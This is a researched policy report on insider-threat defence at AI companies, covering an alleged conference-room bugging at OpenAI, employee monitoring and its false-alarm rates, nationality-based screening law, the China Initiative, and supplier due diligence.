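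Camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several dates before OpenAI found the first recorder. He had no authority to enter the room or attend its meetings. According to the complaint, he went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. He left a bag in another room the same day, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI had already found the first recorder by then, though some later news reports give 5 October as the day he planted it.

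Prosecutors also say that Alfozan used a workplace tool between 17 August and 16 September to ask where executives and outside partners met. From 24 September, they say, someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder, encrypt its memory card and access it remotely. According to prosecutors, that account shared several identifiers with his own, and the questions mentioned details of the device that OpenAI later found.

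The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Unlike in an economic espionage case, prosecutors don't have to prove that a trade secret was involved or that he intended to help a foreign government. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

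The allegations about the arrested OpenAI employee's Saudi contacts come mainly from the prosecutors' argument for keeping him in jail. Prosecutors said he had often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in the kingdom. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100". Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would wait until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks" that listed finding an apartment and a job for his wife.

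Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of parental leave. After his arrest, his wife and infant son flew there on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to prosecutors cited in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said Alfozan had been proud to work at OpenAI. Pernik also described the ticket as "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

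On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, and Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque.

Tse changed his mind on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He set bond at $1 million, required Alfozan to wear an ankle monitor and barred him from leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to pay half the bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

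The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. In their motion, they said investigators had found dozens of recordings, including one of a meeting with foreign government representatives and many that may contain trade secrets. They also described AI-written transcripts sorted by date and content, and messages with officials at the Saudi communications ministry (Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026)). If the motion is right, other recording probably came first, since a recorder in place for two days would hardly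 explain dozens of recordings. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

The evidence that Alfozan planted the device looks fairly strong, though no jury has heard it. The evidence that he did so for Saudi Arabia is much weaker. A royal's interest in hiring a Saudi engineer for a national AI project is also consistent with ordinary recruitment. The offer to pay his bail is unusual, but Saudi consulates have paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes in America, and some of those people then fled. The offer is therefore stronger evidence of flight risk than of spying. Saudi Arabia could have planted or recruited him, he could have volunteered, or he could have wanted the recordings for his own career.

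OpenAI seems to have handled the discovery well. ABC News says the footage of the suspect at the television came from a hidden camera, which suggests that the company quietly watched the room to see who came back. The arrest came nine days after the discovery. But if the prosecutors' account of the recordings is right, someone had already been listening to the company's executives for some time before anyone checked behind the television.

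### TSMC's monitoring

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said in August 2025 that routine monitoring had uncovered unauthorised activity and possible leaks of trade secrets. Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people that month. One, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip-equipment maker. Prosecutors said he asked former colleagues for details of TSMC's newest process so that his new employer could win more orders for its etching machines.

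According to press reports, the employees opened files remotely and photographed their screens. Monitoring only for uploads would not have detected this. TSMC apparently noticed the unusual pattern of file access, which the employees couldn't avoid creating.

Prosecutors showed no link to a foreign state. They used Taiwan's national security law because it criminalizes taking certain core technologies for use abroad, whoever benefits. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the offence. Tokyo Electron had fired Chen and said it had found no evidence that the company had instructed him. The case is good evidence that access monitoring can catch employees who help a former colleague, but weaker evidence that it can catch people recruited by intelligence officers, who would probably tell them to open only a few files a week.

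### Why most alarms are false

Thieves are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are thieves, and its detector flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 4.5 thieves and about 50 innocent people, so only about 8% of the people it flags will be thieves.

| Innocent staff wrongly flagged | False alarms | Thieves flagged | Share of flags that are right |
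|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90% |

Catching more thieves barely raises the share of flagged staff who are thieves. If the detector with a 1% error rate caught all five, the share would rise only to 9%. Reducing false alarms raises it far more. False alarms also add up when the company repeats the test. If the detector runs every month and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 11% of innocent staff at least once in a year.

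A follow-up check helps a lot. Suppose analysts review each flag, correctly clearing 95% of the innocent people and keeping 90% of the thieves. About 2.5 innocent people and four thieves remain, so 62% of the remaining suspicions are right. However, the two stages together miss 19% of the thieves. Because the review clears most of the innocent people flagged, a flag should start a quiet review and never be grounds for dismissal by itself.

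The US National Research Council made the same argument about polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In its example, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs.

### How accurate the detectors are

Companies rarely share data on real thefts, so researchers mostly test detectors on simulated ones. A popular dataset from CERT simulates the computer activity of 4,000 employees, including five malicious insiders, over about 17 months. Aaron Tuor and colleagues used it in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017). Their neural network learned each user's normal behaviour and scored how unusual each day was. On average, malicious activity scored higher than about 95.5% of all activity.

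4.5% of 4,000 people is 180 people a day, and an analyst working down the list from the top would have to check about that many to reach a typical malicious one. Papers that report simple accuracy are even less informative, because a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate in the company with five thieves.

Google has reported much better results with an AI system called Facade. It has used the system since 2018 to look for suspicious activity by staff, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which recounts Wall Street Journal reporting. The system learns which documents and data a person would normally open, given their work and the people they work with, and flags access that doesn't fit. *Facade* (2024), a paper by Google's researchers, reports a false-alarm rate below 0.01% for detecting attackers. That rate would put a company in the bottom row of the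 table if the detector still caught 90% of thieves.

Google tested Facade partly on attacks staged by its own security testers, who may behave differently from a patient thief. Facade was also running when Ding uploaded files, but the files he opened were related to his job, so his access probably looked normal. A detector like this is probably best at catching people who look for files outside their own work. Limiting access forces thieves to do that, so the two controls work better together.

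### The new counterintelligence staff

AI companies are hiring counterintelligence staff to review flagged activity. The workforce-data company Revelio Labs counted 33 such hires at Anthropic in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's number rose from nine to 22 in a year, and Nvidia hired 16 people in 2026. Most salaries fall between $200,000 and $500,000, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026).

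These numbers depend on how Revelio classifies jobs, and they measure spending on defence, not its results, but the growth is too large to dismiss as a change in job titles. Constantin reports that some of Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence agencies hold "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring the company's own staff. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. Quantum start-ups will struggle to compete for such recruits, since one experienced investigator could cost as much as two or three physicists.

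OpenAI also trains ordinary staff. The Korea Daily reports examples from the company's briefings, including a Russian operation that sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. AI companies also ask staff to use privacy screens on public transport, wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them, and be careful about wearing company-branded clothes. Whiteboards are probably a more common source of leaks than attempts at seduction.

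Many approaches now start online. In an April 2025 bulletin, the US NCSC warned that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were targeting current and former government employees by posing as consultancies, recruiters and think tanks on professional networking sites. An approach often begins with flattery and generous pay for a short report on public information. Later requests get closer to secrets, and by then the person has already taken money. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2023 that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

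The same method works on AI researchers, who often get unsolicited job offers and can't easily tell which are fake. A company can ask staff to report any offer to pay them for advice about their work, and offer to check who is behind it. This will work only if staff don't fear that reporting a recruiter will make them look disloyal.

### Does supportive management reduce harm?

CERT's guide recommends positive incentives as well as controls. Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon explain why in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). They surveyed organisations with insider-threat programmes and found less insider misbehaviour where employees felt more supported by their employer. The survey was small and relied on the programmes' own accounts. It also can't show that support reduced misbehaviour, since a company may treat its staff with more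 suspicion after a theft.

A 1990 field study by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg gives better evidence about cause. A manufacturer cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons at length and apologised, while those at the other gave a short, cold announcement. Theft rose at both plants but much more at the second, and there was no such rise at a third plant where pay was not cut. The study covered only three plants, and the workers were stealing tools and supplies, not secrets.

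Good management probably reduces theft by resentful employees, including some who would otherwise volunteer to help a foreign state. It won't change the mind of a planted insider, but it could matter a lot for a coerced one, who has to choose between obeying the threat and telling the employer. Employees who expect help for their frightened family are much more likely to come forward than those who expect to lose their jobs. A company can encourage this at little expense by promising not to punish people who report an approach promptly.

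### Surveillance, trust and whistleblowing

Critics argue that monitoring staff can make a company less safe. *Stripped of Agency* (2022), by Chase Thiel and colleagues, provides some support for this. In a survey, monitored American employees reported breaking more workplace rules than unmonitored ones. The researchers then gave about 200 people tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them they were being watched. The watched group cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated.

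But monitoring also catches and deters theft. *Cleaning House* (Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiting staff. Identifiable theft fell by 22%, and revenue rose. The study deserves more weight than a laboratory task because it covers real workplaces with real money at stake. But espionage is infrequent and hard to count, unlike restaurant theft.

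The worry that companies will use these controls against whistleblowers is harder to answer. A whistleblower and a thief can look identical in the logs, because both open documents outside their usual work, copy them and contact outsiders. AI companies also hold information that the public has a strong interest in, such as evidence that a model is dangerous. A security team that reports to the chief executive could use its tools to identify an employee whose disclosures embarrassed that executive.

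Events at OpenAI have made staff more suspicious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom the company dismissed in 2024 for an alleged leak, says he had earlier annoyed its leaders by telling the board that security against foreign theft was poor. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Shortly before Alfozan's arrest, the company was defending its firing of three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers denied wrongdoing. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right in either dispute, and colleagues deciding whether to report something face the same problem.

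The law protects some whistleblowers. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars developers from punishing certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Neither law generally protects a person who gives documents to a journalist, and neither stops a security team from reading the logs.

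Defenders of monitoring can reply that a programme doesn't need to watch everything. Google could have caught Ding with records of files leaving its systems, without reading anyone's messages. A company can focus monitoring on its most valuable assets, tell staff what it records, and keep its channel for reporting safety concerns separate from the security team. It can also require someone outside management, such as an independent director, to approve any investigation of a person who has recently raised a concern. This would delay some investigations of real threats, but the company could still restrict access to the weights while it waited for approval.

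The case for monitoring is convincing for downloads of model weights or chip designs, which few employees have a legitimate reason to copy. It is much weaker for algorithmic insights, because employees share them in conversation, and a company that tries to control conversation will end up recording who talks to whom. A frontier company should probably accept some leakage of insights so that staff will still tell it when something is wrong.

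## Screening staff by nationality or foreign ties

After the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire argued that American technology companies should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), quoting The Washington Post. Six months earlier, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had called foreign recruits a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship for them.

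An employer can screen people on four different grounds, and the law treats them very differently.

| Ground | What the employer looks at | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Passport or immigration status | Mostly unlawful against citizens, permanent residents and refugees, unless a law or government contract requires it |
| Ethnic or national origin | Name, ancestry or birthplace | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions |
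| Undisclosed foreign ties | Hidden jobs, contracts, funding or talent-plan awards | Generally lawful if everyone in the same role gets the same questions |
| Conduct | Unusual copying, false statements, breaches of access rules | Generally lawful if the same rules apply to everyone |

Screening by citizenship would have cleared both Charles Lieber and Xiaoqing Zheng. Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, hid a contract with a Chinese talent plan that offered him up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying about it and of tax offences, though nobody accused him of stealing secrets. In 2022 a jury convicted Zheng, a naturalised American, of conspiring to commit economic espionage against General Electric. Screening by citizenship would have flagged Linwei Ding at Google, but also every other Chinese citizen there. His secret job at a Chinese start-up set him apart from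 nearly all of them.

### What American law forbids

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race or national origin. It covers most private employers with 15 or more staff, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025). Title VII does not list citizenship, but a citizenship rule is still illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin, according to *New EEOC Issuance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025). A rule that excludes only Chinese visa holders would probably be illegal for that reason.

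The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from rejecting or firing citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status (U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*). Temporary visa holders don't get this protection, and an employer may prefer a citizen to an equally qualified foreigner. So the Act allows a company to turn away everyone who needs a visa, although some courts let foreigners sue over such policies under an older civil-rights law.

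Title VII has a national security exception, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) summarises. It covers jobs whose security requirements, such as a clearance, come from a statute or a presidential order. A company that decides on its own that Chinese engineers are too risky can't use it.

### Where export law collides with it

Export law can require employers to treat staff differently by nationality, which discrimination law usually forbids. Under the deemed-export rules, an employer may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the licence is decided, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Citizens of partner countries often qualify for an exception, but Chinese citizens mostly don't, outside special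 permissions such as the one for quantum companies. For weapons-related data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

An employer who hires only citizens to guard against theft will probably break the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* explains that the export rules contain no hiring requirements. It advises employers to check citizenship or immigration status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and to keep this check separate from the check for permission to work. According to JD Supra, the department also expects employers to allow reasonable time to get a licence before rejecting someone.

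General Motors combined the two checks and demanded unnecessary documents from new foreign employees. National Law Review reported that a settlement with the department required the company to stop making permanent residents show foreign passports. The difference in penalties still encourages companies to exclude too many people. Before inflation adjustments, the fine for a first case of citizenship discrimination is $250 to $2,000 per person, while a single export violation can cost $300,000 or more, and a deliberate one can lead to prison.

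AI companies have an extra difficulty because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. For example, a researcher testing whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon may receive such information in the model's answer. Companies in other industries log who opened which files. Just Security recommends that AI companies instead log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer.

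The government can also restrict access to a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models in general, but left this out of a June executive order after companies objected.

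### How Britain handles it

British export controls depend mainly on where people are. Under the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, a company in London can usually show a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in the same office without a licence, but it needs one if a British engineer opens the design on a laptop in Shanghai. Transfers inside Britain need a licence mainly when they relate to weapons of mass destruction. British employers therefore run into the American conflict much less often.

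Britain's discrimination law is broader on this point, because the *Equality Act 2010* counts nationality as part of race. But the Act allows discrimination to safeguard national security if it is proportionate. The official notes on *Section 192* give the example of denying people of a particular nationality access to sensitive information to guard against terrorist attacks. A company that wanted to use this exception to protect a trade secret would have to show that national security was at stake and that a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

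Official British guidance in NPSA's *Employment Screening & Vetting* recommends setting the depth of checks by the risk of each role, and lists nationality as only one of many things an employer may check. *Pre-employment vetting of candidates*, from the data regulator (ICO), tells employers to vet applicants only where the law requires it or where they can identify a significant risk, which may include disclosure of trade secrets. Britain does use nationality when it issues visas, requiring many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects to get government clearance first but exempting citizens of several allied countries. The government seems better placed than an employer to make decisions based on nationality, since it has intelligence files to go on and not only a passport.

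### The case for closer scrutiny

People who want closer scrutiny of some nationalities can argue as follows:

1. Some states can legally compel their citizens to help intelligence services.
2. Those states can put pressure on anyone with family at home.
3. A company can vet only a few people in depth.
4. So it should spend most of its vetting on citizens of those states.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, supports the claim about compulsion. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) pointed out that Chinese citizens face imprisonment under the 2017 intelligence law if they refuse their government's requests. The law shows what Beijing may demand, but not how often it does so. American export rules also don't distinguish people by their duties to Beijing. A Chinese citizen with a green card has the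 same duties as one on a work visa, yet needs no export licence.

Pressure through relatives is plausible, and probably a bigger danger than the statute, because Beijing can't easily arrest someone in San Francisco. There is little public evidence of how common it is. Most trade-secret prosecutions involve money or career ambition, though frightened people may never come forward. The larger problem is that this kind of pressure depends on where someone's parents live, so an American citizen born in Shanghai can be as exposed as a Chinese one. A company that took the argument seriously would have to screen by ancestry, which is illegal, or ask everyone about close relatives abroad.

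Nationality does give some information about risk. When defence contractors reported attempts to collect secrets, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency traced 43% of the attempts to East Asia and the Pacific, the most of any region, but the other 57% came from elsewhere (DCSA (2026)). In December 2026 The New York Times found that AI companies face spies from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

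A company with limited resources has reason to choose carefully whom to vet, but nationality isn't necessarily the best basis. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of them Chinese citizens, and four thieves, two of whom are among the 200. Chinese citizens in this company are four times as likely as other employees to be thieves. Vetting all 200 in depth would still include 198 innocent people and miss half the thieves. If only 50 employees can copy the model weights, vetting those 50 would cost a quarter as much and cover everyone who could take the most valuable asset.

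### What the China Initiative found

The US Justice Department tried something close to this approach with its China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and directed prosecutors to look for economic espionage and other offences linked to China. They charged 148 people, according to *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024). Journalists at MIT Technology Review, two of whom discuss their work in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*, built a database of the cases. By December 2021 they had found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Some of the others were still awaiting trial or were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so the final conviction rate among people who faced trial was higher.

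Many of the academic cases were about paperwork rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), of failing to disclose ties to China in grant applications. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported that more than 170 MIT professors signed a letter supporting him, and that the government dropped the case 371 days after his arrest. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, the first academic to go to trial under the China Initiative, was acquitted after a mistrial. In July 2021, the Justice Department also dropped charges against five visiting Chinese scientists accused of hiding military service. Documents from those cases showed that some people inside the FBI had doubted the prosecutions, according to Law360's *'Overheated'*.

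Andrew Lelling, the former US attorney who charged Chen, later wrote that the Initiative began as "sound policy" but "drifted" (WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*). That is a reasonable description. The Initiative also produced the convictions of Zheng and of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who sought aircraft-engine secrets. It did best when investigators followed a particular theft and worst when they started with researchers who had links to China and looked for an offence.

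This problem predates the Initiative. Wu (2021), in a commentary for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, lists naturalised scientists whom the government accused of passing secrets to China before dropping their cases. They include Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, and two researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly. Xi's case collapsed when experts explained that investigators had confused one laboratory device with another. An AI company's security team could easily make a similar mistake about a researcher's ordinary technical emails.

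### Who gets charged, and who gets convicted

Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) found that people of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants in Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. The intended beneficiary of the theft was an American company or person in 48% of cases and Chinese in 34%.

Kim's later study for the Committee of 100, which used cases from 1996 to 2020, found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted, as MIT Technology Review reported. More than 20% of the defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of any offence, according to the South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants*.

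The lower conviction rate is more telling, because it suggests that prosecutors charged one group on weaker evidence. If they had required equally good evidence against everyone, conviction rates should be roughly equal. But the rate could also be lower because some defendants leave for China and the evidence of who benefited is often there. The researchers also identified ethnicity from names, so their figures can't separate Chinese citizens from Americans of Chinese descent.

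In a later study, Kim found that just under half of all defendants allegedly meant to benefit China. The Justice Department used to give a figure of about 80%, but that covered only economic espionage, while Kim also counted ordinary trade-secret theft. A company deciding whom to watch should care more about the broader count, since it loses the same files in either kind of case.

### Few spies, and recruiters who can switch

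*Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from SCCEI at Stanford University, lists 384 individuals charged under the Act between 1996 and 2021. Even if half were of Chinese descent, that is fewer than 200 people in 26 years, from a population of more than five million today. If prosecutors missed 99 thieves for each one they charged, the total would still be under 20,000, or less than half a per cent of that population. The rate is presumably higher among engineers with valuable secrets, but almost everyone affected by a nationality rule would be innocent.

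Recruiters can also switch to people whom a nationality rule doesn't cover. Fake consultancies approach American officials, and according to the American Security Project, China has also tried to recruit Americans who recently lost federal jobs. Switching probably makes recruitment harder, since an intelligence service loses a shared language and any hold over relatives, so the rule might cause some delay. But American defence work shows the limits of hiring only citizens. Security clearances normally require citizenship, and Jonathan Toebbe and Joshua Schulte both had clearances.

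### How much the field depends on foreign researchers

As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a count by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security. Mulligan estimated in 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American.

The share from China is large, but the published figures are easy to misread. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, looked at papers from a leading 2022 conference and found that 47% of the top researchers worldwide, and 38% of those at American institutions, had graduated from Chinese universities. Graduates of American universities made up 37% of the researchers at American institutions. Just Security cites the same tracker for a 38% share among authors at several conferences in 2024, but it may have mixed up the two groups.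 All these figures are based on where people took their first degree, and many of those people are now American citizens. For quantum computing, the FBI's figure of over half covers all foreign-born workers, and a reliable figure for people born in China is hard to find.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. About 45% of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group helped to distribute the survey while the Initiative was in the news, so worried people were probably more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not have left. The same researchers found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010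 to 2,621 in 2021. The increase began well before 2018, and the pandemic and generous Chinese job offers must explain some of it.

Scientific and policy groups mostly draw the same conclusion from such numbers. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, Simon (2026) called nationality-based exclusion "strategic self-harm" and proposed openness by default with strict protection for a few sensitive areas. The Federation of American Scientists has warned that a researcher the government turns down over affiliations may take the same idea to a hostile state. That warning rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it applies at least as well to a company that rejects an engineer. According to Legis1, the US Government Accountability Office reported in January 2026 that agencies funding research had not assessed whether they could apply their safeguards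 without discrimination.

### What AI companies have done

Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Since 2025 the companies have mostly added investigators and restricted access, and no leading AI company has announced a citizens-only rule.

Political pressure on AI companies has grown. In March 2026, in court papers about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, cited the company's reliance on staff with ties to China. In April, Senator Banks (2026) wrote to AI companies asking how they vet people with privileged access. Slashdot reported that after the October arrest, OpenAI employees discussed on the company's messaging system whether the government would press OpenAI to stop hiring foreigners.

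Companies can lose foreign staff even without banning anyone by nationality. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's anti-China statements accounted for about 40% of his reason for leaving. He moved to another American-owned laboratory, so the United States did not lose his expertise in this case.

### What conduct-based checks can and cannot do

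The usual alternative is to look at what people do and whom they deal with. ITAR already contains a version of this. For some transfers, an employer can screen foreign staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Just Security proposes scaling the checks to each person's access:

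- Most staff would go through a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also have a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and go through continuing checks, modelled on those for government clearances.

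Screening by foreign ties would have cleared most of the innocent people whom a nationality rule catches, and it would also have covered Lieber and Zheng. But almost anyone with parents in China travels there and talks to Chinese citizens, so a company that counts every such contact as a warning will recreate nationality screening, and possibly the legal problem too. It would do better to ignore ordinary family visits, concentrate on undisclosed employers, money from foreign state bodies and contact with foreign officials, and ask all staff the same questions wherever they come from.

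Employers also struggle to detect hidden ties. Lyons told senators that a company has no way to know that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. An employer can search company registers, patents and conference listings, but not foreign bank accounts. Direct questions are still useful, because a false answer gives the employer a clear reason to dismiss someone without proving espionage. But questions won't identify a person with no suspicious history whose family receives a threat the following year.

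In California, if an outside firm investigates a job applicant's background, the employer must tell the applicant, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Lyons objects that these disclosures would show a spy what investigators know. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This could build on the vetting help offered in Trump's June memo.

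Government vetting would find more hidden ties than any company could find alone. It would also let an official end someone's career at a frontier laboratory for reasons that neither the person nor the employer can see. Xi had to know what he was accused of before he could show that investigators had misread his emails. An employee who loses access on a secret recommendation should at least be able to appeal to a reviewer who has read the file and understands the technology.

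## Supply-chain due diligence

An AI company can vet every employee and still depend on hundreds of outside firms that it knows much less about. Supply-chain due diligence means checking who owns, controls and can influence a company's suppliers, investors, partners and customers, and what access each has. The company needs to know both whether an attacker could use a supplier to get in and whether an investor, partner or customer could get knowledge out.

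Suppliers and investors need different checks. A company mostly needs to know how good a supplier's security is, because a spy can get in by hacking an honest supplier. Ownership matters more for an investor, which can have excellent security and still work for a foreign government. Some firms raise both concerns because they are both suppliers and investors. Amazon and Google, for example, rent Anthropic the computers on which it trains and runs its models, and each owns part of Anthropic.

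### Checking suppliers step by step

Due diligence starts with identifying every outsider who has access to something worth stealing, including small suppliers. In 2013, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to break into the American retailer Target and took about 40 million card numbers. The review should also cover the people who do each supplier's work. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, while less skilled Americans typed in the commands for them. Microsoft ended the practice within days.

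Next, the company finds out who owns the suppliers on the map. It looks up each supplier's shareholders, then their shareholders, until it reaches a person, a government or a company listed on a stock exchange. At each step it should check who can give orders as well as who holds shares. A lender that can call in a loan may have more influence than a shareholder with 30%. Public registers don't reveal every owner. British companies must name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, so four allies with 20% each can stay off the register. Many offshore registers are closed to the public.

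Risks can enter a supply chain through a supplier's own suppliers. In 2022 the Pentagon briefly stopped accepting F-35 fighters after it learned that a magnet in one pump contained an alloy made in China. Officials said the magnet posed no security risk, but it had gone unreported several tiers down in a very closely controlled supply chain. No company can trace every supplier at every tier. A company with 300 suppliers, each with 30 of its own, could have 9,000 firms in the second tier alone.

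The company ranks suppliers by the harm each could do if it turned hostile or a hostile state took it over, and traces only the most dangerous ones in depth. Spending is a poor guide to that harm, because a caterer may cost more than the firm that backs up the research files.

The supplier's contract should limit subcontracting, allow inspections, and require the supplier to delete data when the work ends and to report a breach or change of owner quickly. Fast reporting matters a lot. Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used, discovered an intruder on 9 November 2025 but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. The data included names and email addresses of people who used OpenAI's developer service, which are useful for writing convincing fake messages. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and told its customers the next day. A contract can shorten such a delay, but it won't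 deter a supplier that is secretly working for a state.

Limiting suppliers' access is probably the most valuable step, because it works even if the company has misjudged a supplier. Suppose ten suppliers have permanent access to the research network, and each has a 3% chance of a serious compromise in a year. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is 26%. With three suppliers, it is 9%. The company can often give the other seven a copy of what they need, or an account that expires after each job.

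Finally, the company has to recheck its suppliers, because their ownership can change. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors. Google and OpenAI both moved to end their work with Scale. No foreign state was involved, but a supplier that was acceptable in May could be revealing its customers' plans to a rival by July.

### What NIST and the US NCSC add

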